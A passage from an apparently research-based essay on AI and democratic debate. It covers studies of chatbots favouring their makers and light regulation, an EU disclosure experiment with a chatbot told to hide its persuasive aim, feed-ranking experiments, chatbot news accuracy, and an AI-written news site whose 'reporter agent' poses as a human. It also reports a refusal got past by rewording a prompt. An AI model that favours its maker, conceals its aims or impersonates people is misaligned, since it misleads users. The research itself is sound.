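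A correlation can also hide a tilt toward looser rules. Suppose three proposals would each relax a rule, and a Deliberative Poll changes support for them by −1, 0 and +1 points. If chats changed support by −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5 points, the correlation would be perfect, even though the chats left people half a point more permissive on every proposal than the poll did. Some of the real proposals did not relax rules, so a permissive tilt would probably have weakened the correlation, but it could still have been present.

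Using Meta's forum as the standard raises further doubts when the subject is AI, because it took place almost two years before GPT-5 came out and people have learned a great deal about chatbots since. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll on it. They say the same problem may be especially serious for AI, but they kept the chatbot topics because the poll was fairly recent. They also acknowledge that no Deliberative Poll is entirely free of bias and that their findings apply only to Americans.

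Meta also commissioned the forum and had a stake in its subject. If the forum was biased, chatbots with the same bias would score well on the benchmark. The experiment covered only the forum's narrow agenda. A model could match the forum on all 36 proposals and still mislead people about questions outside it, such as whether AI companies should need a licence or pay for the harm their products cause.

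### Whether models favour their makers

Hewitt and colleagues consider some departures from the polls especially worrying, including any that would materially benefit the company that made the model. Their experiment may have been poorly suited to finding these, because they did not tell the models which company had made them.

That may matter a good deal, judging by *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), which asked models to match names such as GPT and Gemini with pleasant or unpleasant words. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98% of its choices. Through the developer interface, which at the time gave the model no reminder of its identity, it did so in 53%, close to chance. Adding one line saying that it was ChatGPT restored the preference, and a line saying that it was Gemini reversed it. GPT-4o also favoured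 the company behind whichever model it had been told it was. Newer models may identify themselves correctly without a reminder, so it is unclear how far this preference affected the anonymous chats in DeliberationBench.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) is the largest direct test of whether models favour the companies that made them. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 different requests for comment. Other models scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. Some models give favourable answers about every company, and some scandals are worse than others, so Finke and Casper adjusted for both to isolate the extra favour that models showed their own maker. On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 means that a model is always favourable about its own maker and always unfavourable about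 the rest.

The scores were 0.148 for xAI's models, 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant partiality. At all four companies with a significant score, the newest model was the least partial. That may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident, or had no part in a tendency that the models developed in training.

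One of the 25 requests asked whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more. Given a story that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered no and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek. A fair-minded person might give the same answer, since a rival's accusation is weak grounds for a law. Researchers can detect the bias only by comparing many answers about different companies.

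In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in forecasts. They asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google. The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

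People can guard against a chatbot's bias toward its maker by asking a rival company's chatbot, but this helps less when a rule would apply to both companies.

### Whether models favour light regulation

Researchers have barely measured whether chatbots favour light regulation of AI. The closest evidence is about AI in general or policy in general, so any conclusions about AI law are inferences.

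In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models what to study, what career to choose, where to invest and what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. This might be good advice, so the researchers also asked the models to estimate salaries for real American jobs. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimate by about 10%, although the actual salaries in the matched pairs of jobs differed by less than 3%. All 11 models overestimated pay for AI jobs more than for comparable ones. A chatbot that exaggerates the rewards of AI might also exaggerate what the public would lose through strict rules, but the researchers didn't ask the models about rules.

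Chatbots may also tilt opinion by favoring existing policy. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in force, but about 34% of the time when it presented the same trade-off as new. If this applies to AI policy, chatbots would tend to defend the AI Act in the European Union and discourage new AI laws in countries that have few. Discouraging new laws would benefit developers, without anyone having intended it.

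A developer that did want to choose the direction might not find it difficult. infoDOCKET's *Ads in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes tests in which most models put a company's incentives above the user's welfare in many conflicts of interest. In 83% of cases, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. Selling a product differs from arguing against a law, but both would require the model to put someone else's interest before the user's.

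Users can't easily notice any of this. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) let 24 people who knew little about two AI bills explore them with a chatbot that linked its statements to passages in the text. The participants asked sensible questions about what the bills covered and who would enforce them. They took the citations as a sign that the answers were well grounded, but rarely opened them. Even if they had opened every one, they could have confirmed only that the bills contained the cited passages. They would not have learned which other passages or arguments the chatbot tended to leave out.

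Finke and Casper suggest that developers train models to disclose their conflicts of interest, as Claude already did in a small fraction of their tests. Betley and colleagues found that Claude often mentioned such a conflict in its reasoning about the AI bubble, but rarely acknowledged that the conflict had affected its estimate. A user who reads such a disclosure knows to be careful, but not how much to adjust the answer.

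## The EU's duty to disclose AI, and an experiment that tested it

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that offer chatbots in the European Union to make sure users know they are talking to AI. One of the rule's purposes is to protect public debate, so it is the kind of norm that premise 4 of the circle calls for. In the last week of July, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether telling users that a persuasive chatbot is AI weakens its effect. That notice made almost no difference, but one that also revealed the chatbot's goal cut the effect by about half.

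### What Article 50 requires

The Act distinguishes providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, who use one for anything beyond purely personal activity. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design any system meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A provider may leave it out if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

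The law also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, sound, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list manipulation at scale and harm to democratic processes among the risks that Article 50 should reduce. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission understands the duty. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but a notice buried in the terms and conditions or a chatbot labelled an "assistant" is not. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, health advice and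 AI companions, but its examples do not include political campaigning.

The notice has to disclose only that the other party is artificial. Under the guidelines, AI agents should also disclose the person they act for. An agent that messages voters for a campaign might therefore have to name the campaign, although Article 50 does not require this and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Even if the agent had to name the campaign, it would not have to disclose that it was trying to change the voter's mind. The duty doesn't apply if a campaign worker checks a chatbot's draft and sends it personally, because the voter is then corresponding with a human.

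### The ban on manipulation and the rules on political advertising

The Act's Article 5 is stricter. It bans some AI practices outright, and its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, this ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, a passage of the Act's preamble, mentions harm to health and financial interests in particular, and says that common advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

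A campaign chatbot that hides its purpose could well count as deceptive. But changing someone's opinion about pensions doesn't clearly distort their behaviour, and it would be hard to prove that the change caused anyone significant harm. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover most political persuasion.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Its definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence a legislative or regulatory process, so a paid advertisement against a new AI law would qualify. The label must identify the advertisement as political and name its sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor,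 and any law or vote it concerns. A longer notice states how much was spent and whether the money came from public or private sources. If the sponsor used personal data to target people, those people must be able to find out how, including whether an AI system did the targeting.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that this regulation does not govern AI chatbots. That may be slightly too strong, because the regulation's definition covers messages spread "by any means", which might arguably include a persuasive chatbot that a campaign paid a firm to run. But the labelling rules apply to advertising services, which somebody normally pays for, and according to the regulation's preamble, an organisation's in-house work matters only for the rules on targeting. An AI company that instructed its own chatbot to argue against regulation would therefore seem to escape the label. Article 50 would require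 the company to tell users that they were talking to AI, but not that it had told the AI which side to take.

### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 UK adults through Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and party. Each person rated a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six exchanges, and rated it again. The 60 policies and the chatbot's instructions came from the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing this goal. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

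All participants talked to the same chatbot, but the notices on the survey page differed. The control group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence stating that they were talking to a chatbot. They had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. For the third group, the card also stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot's server received no information about which notice each participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adjust its arguments accordingly.

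| Notice | Participants | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The labelled group's slightly larger rise means little, because its members began with slightly lower support for their policies, and people who start lower tend to rise more. After adjusting for this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points.

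An ordinary significance test could not show that the label was useless, because a small or careless experiment would also find no significant difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 3.7 points in either direction before collecting data. If the label had changed persuasion by 3.7 points, an estimate this close to zero would turn up only about 2 times in 1,000. The data are still consistent with an effect of about 2 points either way, so a label might remove up to a sixth of the chatbot's influence, but it could not plausibly remove a third.

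### Why the label made so little difference

Almost all participants could tell without a label that they were talking to an AI. When the researchers asked whom they had talked to, 98% of the control group said an AI chatbot, although nobody had told them. Nearly 30% of that group wrongly remembered seeing a label. Among participants who were shown the label, 98% recalled it afterwards.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier experiments with similar results. Written messages persuaded people just as well with an AI label, and conversations persuaded them about equally whether they thought they were talking to a human or a machine. If people respond mainly to the arguments, they have little reason to resist them after learning that a machine produced them.

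Article 50 may still serve a purpose. Most people who open a chatbot know it is AI, but someone who gets a phone call in a natural voice, or an answer from a stranger on a social network, may not know what they are dealing with. If a thousand automated accounts pose as citizens who oppose a law, readers may overestimate how many people oppose it, which damages equal standing even if no post persuades anybody. A label could correct that mistake. The experiment did not test such cases, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that labels may still be useful in feeds.

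### What changed when people knew the aim

Disclosing the aim and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (margin of error about 2.4 points). The estimated reduction appeared for all 60 policies. People who knew the aim wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so the reduction did not come from their giving up on the conversation. About 15% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups, based on a count of phrases such as "not convinced". They reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments but were not significantly angrier.

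This looks more like deliberation than simple rejection. People who know that somebody wants to change their mind have a reason to look for what the case leaves out, and these participants seem to have done so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr are rightly cautious about the explanation, since they measured counterarguing after people had given their final ratings. Some participants, having just been warned that the chatbot would try to persuade them, may also have been reluctant to admit that it had.

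Support still rose by 6.3 points among people who had seen the full disclosure. Part of that rise may come from answering the same questions twice, because the experiment had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation. The rest does not necessarily mean the disclosure failed, since no shift at all would suggest that people had stopped listening. But the experiment measured only how far opinions moved, not whether the reasons given justified the change.

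Participants who knew the campaign's aim found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, whereas the AI label alone had no such effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might also want chatbots to explain policies and build support for them, and would face the same suspicion. This suspicion gives even worthy campaigns a reason to disclose as little as they can.

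### How well the result would hold outside the experiment

The experiment used 60 policies on which the earlier chatbots had been relatively persuasive. This was sensible, since a notice can't reduce an effect that doesn't exist, but it means 12.6 points overstates how far a chatbot would move people on an average issue. The reduction was similar for the more and less persuadable halves of the list. The experiment also tested one model and one style of persuasion on British participants, so the size of the effect could differ for EU citizens or for a chatbot that relied on stories or flattery.

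People may also get used to the notice. The European Commission warns in its guidelines of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere. About a fifth of the people who saw the fuller notice could not correctly recall it a few minutes later, even though they could not skip it. Someone who sees a similar notice every week would probably read it less carefully. However, people in a real campaign could leave as soon as they learned the aim, while participants in the experiment had to complete two exchanges. The experiment may therefore have missed an important way disclosure protects people.

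The biggest practical problem is that the notice depends on the deployer's honesty. The researchers disclosed everything, including the embarrassing order to hide the goal. They tested disclosure of the aim, the method and the concealment together, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from people learning about the concealment. A campaign could drop that order, tell the chatbot to "help voters understand the policy", and choose a model that was already persuasive from its training. The published instructions would then be accurate, but voters would not learn from them that the chatbot was meant to persuade.

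Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The rules on political advertising are a partial model. Sponsors must declare truthfully whether an advertisement is political, and the maximum fine can reach 6% of annual income or worldwide turnover. But firms that carry the advertisements have to question only declarations that are manifestly wrong. For chatbots, an auditor would need access to the instructions running on the server and perhaps to samples of conversations. The duty would also have to apply to deployers, because a provider that sells a general-purpose chatbot may not know what a campaign has instructed it to do.

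Developers' own safeguards are a poor substitute for such a rule. In a trial before the experiment, the OpenAI model refused 5 times out of 10 when asked to campaign for a flat tax that would raise taxes for people on lower incomes. After the researchers changed the wording to "some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", it complied 10 times out of 10.

Even an honest deployer can disclose only an aim that it has. A voter who asks an ordinary assistant about AI regulation is using a system that nobody has instructed to take a side. If training has left that assistant with a slight preference for its maker or for existing policy, reading its instructions would not reveal the preference.

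### How the rule could change

EU institutions negotiated the AI Act, including Article 50, in the usual way, which few people would call the free and equal discussion Cohen describes. Belgium's citizens' panel met too late to alter the Act. Within two weeks of Article 50 taking effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had published evidence of its main weakness. Public research bodies in Taiwan and Bavaria supported their work, so they did not depend on AI companies for money, although they depended on OpenAI for the model. This is some evidence against lock-in, since outsiders could still test an imperfect rule and explain how to improve it.

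The finding still has to reach someone with authority to act on it. The EU has shown that it can amend the Act quickly, but amendments can weaken the law as easily as strengthen it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, while the experiment was under way. It left the chatbot duty in Article 50 unchanged, revising only the article's paragraph on codes of practice, which concerns marking AI-generated content. It also postponed other obligations. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, reports that penalties for high-risk systems were on hold when Article 50 began to apply.

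A binding duty for chatbots to disclose their aims would probably need a new vote by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether Article 50's list of systems needs amending. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) notes that the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices, which includes manipulation. The Commission could revise its guidelines much sooner, for instance by adding political persuasion to the settings that call for reminders, but guidelines cannot create a new legal duty.

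The political advertising regulation may offer a shorter route. It lets the Commission use scientific research as a basis for adding items to the notice that accompanies an advertisement, if people need the information to understand the advertisement's wider context and aims. A persuasive chatbot's instructions would fit that description well. The Commission would first have to establish that the regulation covers such chatbots, and even then it would probably not cover those that organisations run for themselves.

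Better notices would still leave much of the problem unsolved. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the new provisions can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves address broader threats to European democracies, including foreign interference and internal division. Article 50's disclosure duty for chatbots also does not cover the systems that rank posts in a feed, because they do not converse with anyone. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings, but the explanation does not show users how a different ranking would have affected their opinions.

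## Experiments on how feed ranking changes political views

Researchers can estimate how a different ranking would affect users' opinions by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and comparing them with users whose feeds stay the same. The best-known experiments seem to contradict one another. One on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes, while two on X found effects, but on different attitudes from each other.

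### How a ranking system chooses posts

The social media platform X outlined its ranking system alongside code that it published in 2026. The system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model based on Grok then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post, for example by liking, reposting or replying to it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

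score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a repost × probability of a repost) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The code that X released in January 2026 leaves out the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*, so outsiders cannot work out how much each kind of engagement counts. A description published with an earlier release, in 2023, did include some weights. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that, if the description was accurate, a like was worth half a repost and a reply 27 reposts.

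An example with invented probabilities illustrates the effect such weights can have. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm explanation of a new AI law, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. The explanation's score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.005, or about 0.21. An angry post about the same law has a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a repost, but a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.84. The angry post ranks higher even if most people who reply would say it is wrong.

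This matters for equal standing because being allowed to speak is of little use to someone nobody hears. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that algorithms largely determine who hears what people say online. A chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, isn't perfectly equal either, because it favours people who post often. Ranking also affects access to information, since users may never see an accurate report that the algorithm ranks low.

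Twitter (now X) studied its feed ranking by comparing it with a chronological feed on which it had kept nearly two million daily users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The comparison measured what people saw, so it doesn't show whether ranking changed their opinions.

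### Three field experiments

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch consenting users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left X's ranking in place but moved hostile partisan posts up or down (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). *Science* published their study in 2025 under a different title. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

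| Experiment | Participants | Length | Change to the feed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months in 2020 | Ranked to chronological | None detected on political attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 10 days in 2024, 7 with altered feeds | Hostile posts moved down, or up | Feelings toward the other party 2.1 points warmer, or 2.5 points colder, out of 100 |
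| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks in 2023 | Chronological to ranked, or the reverse | Policy and news opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; none detected for the reverse |

In the Meta experiment, Guess and colleagues found that users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms than users who kept the ranked feed. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But the two groups still had much the same political attitudes.

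Piccardi and colleagues did not need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model before displaying it. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of the average feed before the experiment. The extension cut exposure to them by 91% in one treatment group and raised it by 23% in another.

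The shifts of about two points are small and have wide margins of error. The true warming effect could plausibly be from 0.2 to 4.1 points. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years' change in how Americans feel about the opposing party, which makes them sound more impressive. But the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended, and nobody knows how long the effects lasted. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

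In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about three quarters of participants were already using the ranked feed, X's default. The effects appeared among those who had been using the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25% came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile.

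The direction of the shift matches what the ranked feed contained. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was only about 1 point higher in the ranked feed. The ranked feed also had fewer posts from news organisations (11%, compared with 27%) and more from political activists (27%, compared with 22%). The change in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

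### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments does not explain the disagreement. The longest found nothing, and the shortest found an effect after a week.

The direction of the switch is a better explanation. Meta's users moved from a ranked feed to a chronological one, and when Gauthier and colleagues tested the same switch on X, they also found no effect. About three times as many people took part in that test as in the test of the opposite switch, which did find an effect, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the difference. If they had tested only the switch that Meta tested, they would probably have concluded that X's ranking had no influence on political opinions.

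Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts that people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. After the experiment, conservative accounts wrote roughly 24% of the posts in these users' chronological feeds, compared with about 15% for people who had never left the chronological feed. Someone who turns ranking off after years of using it therefore still sees posts from many of the accounts that ranking helped them find.

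This may explain the Meta result, but nobody has shown that it does. Facebook and Instagram differ from X, and the experiment on X took place three years later. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one than other users would. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for differences such as age and education, but acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

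The two X experiments also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues varied only one feature of the feed, whereas turning a whole ranking system on or off changes many features at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, seeing fewer uncivil posts might have made people feel warmer toward opponents, while seeing more political posts made them feel colder.

The results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues asked about feelings toward the parties as well as about policy, and the ranked feed changed only the policy answers. One possible reason is that many people have identified with a party for decades but may have formed an opinion about a new criminal investigation only recently. Piccardi and colleagues shifted feelings toward the other party, but they selected posts for that purpose and did not measure opinions on policy.

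Surveys of individuals could also miss effects on the debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate what a chronological feed would do to a network of users. In the model, people divided their attention more evenly among the accounts they already followed, and the debate became less segregated into camps. That could happen without anyone feeling differently about the other party, though real users might not behave as the model assumes.

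### Calmer feeds and tilted feeds

The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that platforms could make political debate less hostile without losing much engagement. They found no significant change in how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted, although a larger study might detect one. Less hostility could make people more open to their opponents' reasons, but the researchers did not test whether it did.

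A platform that can reduce hostility by reordering posts can also reorder them to favour one side, and users may not notice either change. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X. The participants had consented, and university researchers chose how to shift the feed, but on an ordinary feed the platform makes that choice and may change it without telling anyone.

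Even a well-meant attempt to calm a feed requires political judgement. One of the eight features was biased evaluation of politicised facts, and people on opposite sides of a dispute will disagree about which evaluations are biased. Another was opposition to compromise between parties, which may be reasonable if the compromise is bad. Requiring at least four of the features in a post makes it less likely that an ordinary argument will count as hostile. But a platform that used this method on everyone would be giving some citizens a smaller audience because of their views, so it would need to explain its criteria and let people contest them.

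### AI answers as news curators

A feed ranks other people's posts, while a chatbot or AI search tool selects a few sources and writes a single answer from them. Readers may accept that answer without opening any of the sources.

Feeds still reach far more people than chatbots do. In 2026 social media and video networks overtook news organisations' own websites and apps as a source of online news, with 54% of people using them compared with 51%. The figures are from a Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries and territories, reported in The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). That year 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% called them their main source, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*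 (2026) notes that this use is not rising in the UK or the United States.

AI summaries in search results have a wider audience because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot. In a February 2026 survey, 60% of American adults said they read such summaries (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026). Only 13% said they got news from chatbots, according to figures from the same survey quoted by the Social Science Research Council. The 60% covers searches of every kind, so it is a poor measure of how many people read summaries of political news.

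Many people who read AI answers do not go on to read the original reporting. In the 27 places where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the sources, which is at most about half of the chatbot users. Traffic from Google to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*, though AI may be only one of the causes. If news organisations lose income as a result, they will produce less reporting for people and chatbots to draw on.

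Chatbots' measured accuracy on news questions depends heavily on the test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The four best answered more than 90% correctly. On a smaller set of questions, average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. All six did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When the chatbots made mistakes, it was usually because they had found the wrong source or none at all.

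Journalists who judge whole answers are much less impressed. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a test by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and its members in which journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 45% had at least one significant problem and 20% had major factual errors. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they are not neutral judges, but checking sources and context is part of their job. The EBU and BBC also report that, on questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier test to 37%.

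More recent tests of chatbots' accuracy on politics have had mixed results. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error in a test by the company Forum AI. But *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard asked 30 questions containing foreign propaganda, chatbots challenged the false claims more often than search engines did.

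Chatbots did badly in a similar test by Suzgun and colleagues, who slightly altered facts in their questions about the news. Accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the weakest model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that journalists have often debunked well-known propaganda, while nobody has published a correction of a detail that one user misremembered. A chatbot could therefore confidently explain a nonexistent ban to a voter who asks why a new AI law bans something it permits.

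### Which sources an AI answer uses

An accurate answer can still draw on a narrow range of sources. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, tested four AI tools with 100 news queries. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the BBC in none, while Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in more than half of theirs. The test was small, but Suzgun and colleagues also found that chatbots answering the same questions relied on very different sources.

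Business arrangements could also cause such a pattern, perhaps more than political preference does. IPPR points out that the Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, while the BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content. ChatGPT may leave out the BBC because OpenAI is respecting the BBC's wishes. Whatever the cause, someone who relies on ChatGPT will rarely meet the arguments of the Telegraph, a conservative newspaper, and nothing in the answer discloses the business arrangements behind its selection of sources.

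Ordinary search engines were never neutral or especially varied either. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites earlier research showing that their news results came mostly from a few popular outlets, regardless of who was searching. But a page of search results shows several headlines side by side, so readers can notice that newspapers disagree. A single written answer may merge those disagreements or leave them out.

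### What this means for the debate about AI rules

None of the three feed experiments measured opinions about rules for AI, but ranking could plausibly change those opinions. On X, it changed views on policy and current events but not party loyalty, and many people's views on AI law are probably newer and less settled than their views on immigration or crime. The direction of any change is hard to predict, because a feed with more conservative posts might contain more attacks on either regulation or large technology companies.

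The effect on information is easier to infer. If a ranked feed contains less than half as many posts from news organisations, its users will probably see less reporting on a proposed AI law unless they look for it elsewhere. They may see more posts from activists, but ranking by predicted engagement does not particularly favour the activists who have read the proposal carefully. Ranking also determines how far planted or paid-for content spreads.

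Meta develops AI models, and Elon Musk controls both X and the company that makes Grok, so rules for AI could bind the same companies that decide how many people see a post supporting those rules. The experiments provide no evidence that Meta or X has used its ranking to influence the debate over AI rules. Outsiders would struggle to detect such influence because they cannot see the ranking weights, which the companies can change at any time.

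The lasting effect of the accounts people follow is the closest this evidence comes to showing lock-in. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The results from X suggest that this option could protect people who have not yet used a ranked feed, but might do little for those who have. People can still unfollow accounts and read other sources, however, and Gauthier and colleagues were able to discover the effect without X's help, partly because X let its users choose between two feeds. Regulators could make such research easier by requiring platforms to let independent researchers compare different rankings, with users' consent, and publish the results.

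## An AI-written news site and paid influencers in the debate on AI law

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email asking for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. It came from a Michael Chen, who claimed to report for a news site called The Wire by Acutus but appears not to exist. The site, which promised "independent reporting", had published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects from AI policy to pharmacy reform, without naming an editor, an author or an owner. Software appears to have written nearly all of the articles.

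Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI safety non-profit that publishes investigations under the name Model Republic. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston writes that the email was odd because it gave the article's full title in advance, framed the subject in a loaded way, offered only written questions and came from a generic address. He searched for a Michael Chen connected with Acutus and found nobody. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, Chen had also sent an email in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism" to a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

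### What the site's code contained

The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser is better evidence than the emails, which a careless human reporter could have sent. The code included parts of a private editing page, with a box for background that the AI should use "when generating questions and writing the story", another for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask, and a button marked "Generate Story Draft". It also mentioned interviews that a "reporter agent" would upload. Johnston reconstructed the system from this code, without seeing it run, and infers that Chen was the agent, which would explain why Chen offered no phone call.

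The site also left its editorial records open to anyone who knew the address. An automated reviewer checked each article for style, sources and accuracy, and someone, presumably a person, then resolved the problems it had flagged. The median time from the first resolved problem to the last was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. The reviewer's overall verdict was that 42 of the 94 articles needed revision, but the operators published them anyway.

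Many of the site's quotations seem to come from older web pages, but at least one expert replied to the site. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share some thoughts with a production of "independent journalists".

### How far to trust the AI detector

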